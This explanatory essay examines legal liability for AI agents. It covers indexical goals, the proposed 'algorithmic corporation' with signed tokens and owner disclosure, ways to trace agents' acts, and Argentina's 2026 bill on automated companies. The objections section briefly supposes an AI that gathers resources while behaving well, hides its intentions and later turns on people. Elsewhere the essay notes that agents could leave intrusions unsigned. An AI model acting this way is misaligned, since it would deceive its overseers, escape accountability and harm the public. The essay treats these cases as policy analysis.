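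The result is different if an instance's goal is to be the one that does the job. Philosophers call such a goal indexical. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro doesn't achieve that goal when a friend gets there. Similarly, deleting an instance with an indexical goal would defeat the goal, even if another copy did the job.

Deleting an instance can stop harm in progress, but it may also destroy the best record of what the instance was told and why it acted. Pausing the instance and saving its memory would usually be wiser. A sanction has a lasting effect only if it reaches something the instances share, such as their money, computing power, access to other systems or the weights.

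### A company owned by humans and run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of owner would take effect only after it appeared in a public record.

The company's decisions would depend on digital keys. One AI manager would start with a secret key that can make binding commitments for the whole company, and could then issue tokens with narrower powers. In the internet story, one Claude instance might be able to inspect the network's settings but not change them, another to spend up to $100, and the GPT-7 service only to read. A bank would check each signature against a public register in a fraction of a second, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate, without needing to know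 whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday.

An A-corp would be legally responsible for every act signed with a valid token. An ordinary employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't, because the law wouldn't recognise any smaller AI unit inside it. Investigators would trace the signature to a token, the token to the manager's key, and the key to the company and its owners. A court could then seize the company's assets. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although courts could make them pay personally if they had used the company for fraud or left it with too little money.

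The proposal would eventually make registration compulsory, because voluntary checks don't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and some buyers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Agents that act in public would need an A-corp, and businesses would have to check the agents' credentials. A narrower version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

The scheme has a gap because many harmful acts need no signature. The contractor's access point was protected by a password, and the default one worked. There was no reason for it to require an A-corp's certificate. Under the paper's scheme, an act without a certificate is not an act of the company, which is sensible for contracts but not for break-ins. An agent could sign its purchases but not its intrusions, and courts would need another rule to decide who is responsible for the intrusions.

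### Would competition produce coherent companies?

The A-corp is also meant to solve the problem of thick identity through competition for resources. An agent needs computing power to run and money to pursue most goals, and an A-corp would be its lawful way to hold both. If the manager gives broad powers to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend everything, and the manager has no legal remedy. A sensible manager would therefore share control slowly.

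In the paper's example, an instance that has been told to book a flight to Istanbul holds the company's key. A second instance, told to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks to join. The first might let it look up prices for a car to the airport, and give it more freedom only after it has proved useful. Companies whose managers choose badly would run out of money and close. In time, the survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and the law could steer them with damages and fines.

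Competition might never remove all the badly organised A-corps if new ones keep arriving. Suppose that half of new A-corps are badly organised, and that 20% of these fail each year, compared with 5% of the others. If the same number of A-corps start each year, a fifth of all A-corps will still be badly organised in the long run. People will also suffer harm before the market removes the worst ones.

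Owners can also weaken the pressure. One owner might keep funding a chaotic A-corp because it is occasionally useful. Another might take out all the profits, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, which would leave the agents inside with little to lose.

Short jobs are a bigger problem, because the agents in the story finish in 20 minutes and the FBI arrives three months later. If an agent's only goal is a faster connection today, a fine in three months can't deter it. The argument works better for an agent that runs a business for years, such as those running the vending machine and the warehouse in the paper's other examples.

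A coherent company can still break the law. An A-corp with few assets, like a developer facing a disaster it could never pay for, has little reason to avoid a very large loss. Requiring a minimum amount of capital would help, but it could make agents too expensive for small users.

Ordinary companies give the theory some support, since competition removes many that waste money. But after centuries of corporate law, many still have managers who enrich themselves at the owners' expense. A-corps would probably make it easier to find someone to sue. The idea that they would turn a swarm into one coherent agent is much more speculative.

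### Replies to objections

Arbel and colleagues use words like "want" only to describe an AI agent's behaviour. Their proposal depends on whether the agent acts differently when its resources are at risk. This is their reply to readers who may think the proposal treats AI agents too much like humans, since fines work on people partly because people feel fear and disappointment.

A harder objection is that an A-corp could help an AI gather resources while it behaves well, until it is powerful enough to turn on people. The reply is that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and courts could at least see and seize those held by an A-corp. A lawful way to prosper would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that depend on trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue. This visibility would help, but courts would have to seize the resources before the AI turned on people, and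 an AI that patiently hid its intentions would give them no reason to act.

A-corps might also come to control much of the economy. Their defenders answer that someone will receive the profits of automation anyway, perhaps a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money, and voters could keep them out of critical industries.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms. He expects these businesses to be most useful to criminals, and they could register in whichever country has the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues respond that governments can make registration a condition of things that are hard to do without, such as access to American markets and computing power.

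Their paper promises to address two further worries, criminals who switch identities and single catastrophic harms, but doesn't. The threat of having its assets seized afterwards can't deter an agent whose plan only has to succeed once.

### Simpler ways to trace an act

Governments could make agents easier to trace without creating a new kind of company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance, such as one chat session, just as each Boeing 747 has its own. Anyone dealing with the instance could use it to look up safety certifications or find out whom to contact if something goes wrong.

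The table compares this with other methods, first for a hosted model and then for a copy that someone runs on private hardware.

| Method | Hosted model | Copy on private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each instance | The provider can attach one automatically | The operator can leave it out, but banks and websites can refuse to deal with the instance |
| Activity logs | The provider keeps them, and a court can demand them | The operator can delete or rewrite them |
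| Signed actions | A signature links an act to a key | The same, but the operator can leave harmful acts unsigned |
| Registration | The provider can turn away unregistered agents | An unregistered agent still runs, but can't deal with anyone who checks |
| Every act counts as the deployer's | Account and payment records usually lead to the deployer | The rule still applies, but investigators have to find the deployer |

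Signatures have limits even on a provider's servers, because anyone who steals a key can sign with it. Logs are more trustworthy if the provider regularly sends a fingerprint of them to an outsider, who could tell if someone changed them later.

None of these methods can force someone with a private copy to cooperate. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen weights without the computing resources to run them to DNA in a test tube. That is less reassuring for a model that fits on a laptop than for one that needs a data centre. Investigators then have to rely on ordinary evidence such as internet addresses, payments and seized computers. The FBI presumably found the house in the story in much this way, without knowing which AI had acted.

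If every act is treated as the deployer's, it doesn't matter whether one instance or 44 did the job. People who must pay for their agents' accidents have a reason to choose safer agents, buy insurance or do without an agent, even if they can't supervise each decision. Arbel and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that making humans pay achieves no deterrence if they couldn't practicably have prevented the harm.

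The rule is hard on a householder who only tapped "yes", so for consumer products, treating the company that sells the assistant as the deployer would be fairer. The rule also leaves disputes when several companies' agents work together. Courts could let the victim collect in full from any of them, as under the European rules, and the deployers could then use their logs to divide the damages among themselves. For most agents, this would probably achieve more than an A-corp at a lower cost. A separate legal entity makes more sense for an agent that runs a business with little supervision.

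### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. These would be close to A-corps, but with fewer safeguards. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* reports that existing Argentine law does not provide for a company without people. The bill would replace the companies law of 1972, according to Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*.

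In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues describe a bill that would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause. Arbel and colleagues approve of the liability rule but call the naming rule "a label, not a leash". The bill has no register of digital keys and doesn't require owners to identify themselves, so a victim might never learn which company's agents were responsible.

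President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it days later, warning that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

A Senate committee took up the bill on 24 June. According to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that supervises companies, told the committee that the reform would not change the rules on civil and criminal liability. Keeping those rules doesn't settle how to establish intent, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators, a difficulty that Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) had raised two weeks earlier.

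The debate resumed on 11 August, as Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) attributes this concession by the government to objections raised in the preceding weeks. When Bullrich made the announcement, the final wording was still under discussion, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September.

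Bullrich spoke of human control, but also said that management should include at least one competent "legal person", a term that covers companies. If the final text allowed any company to fill that role, one automated company could name another as the party responsible for it, and a victim might have to trace responsibility through several companies to reach a human.
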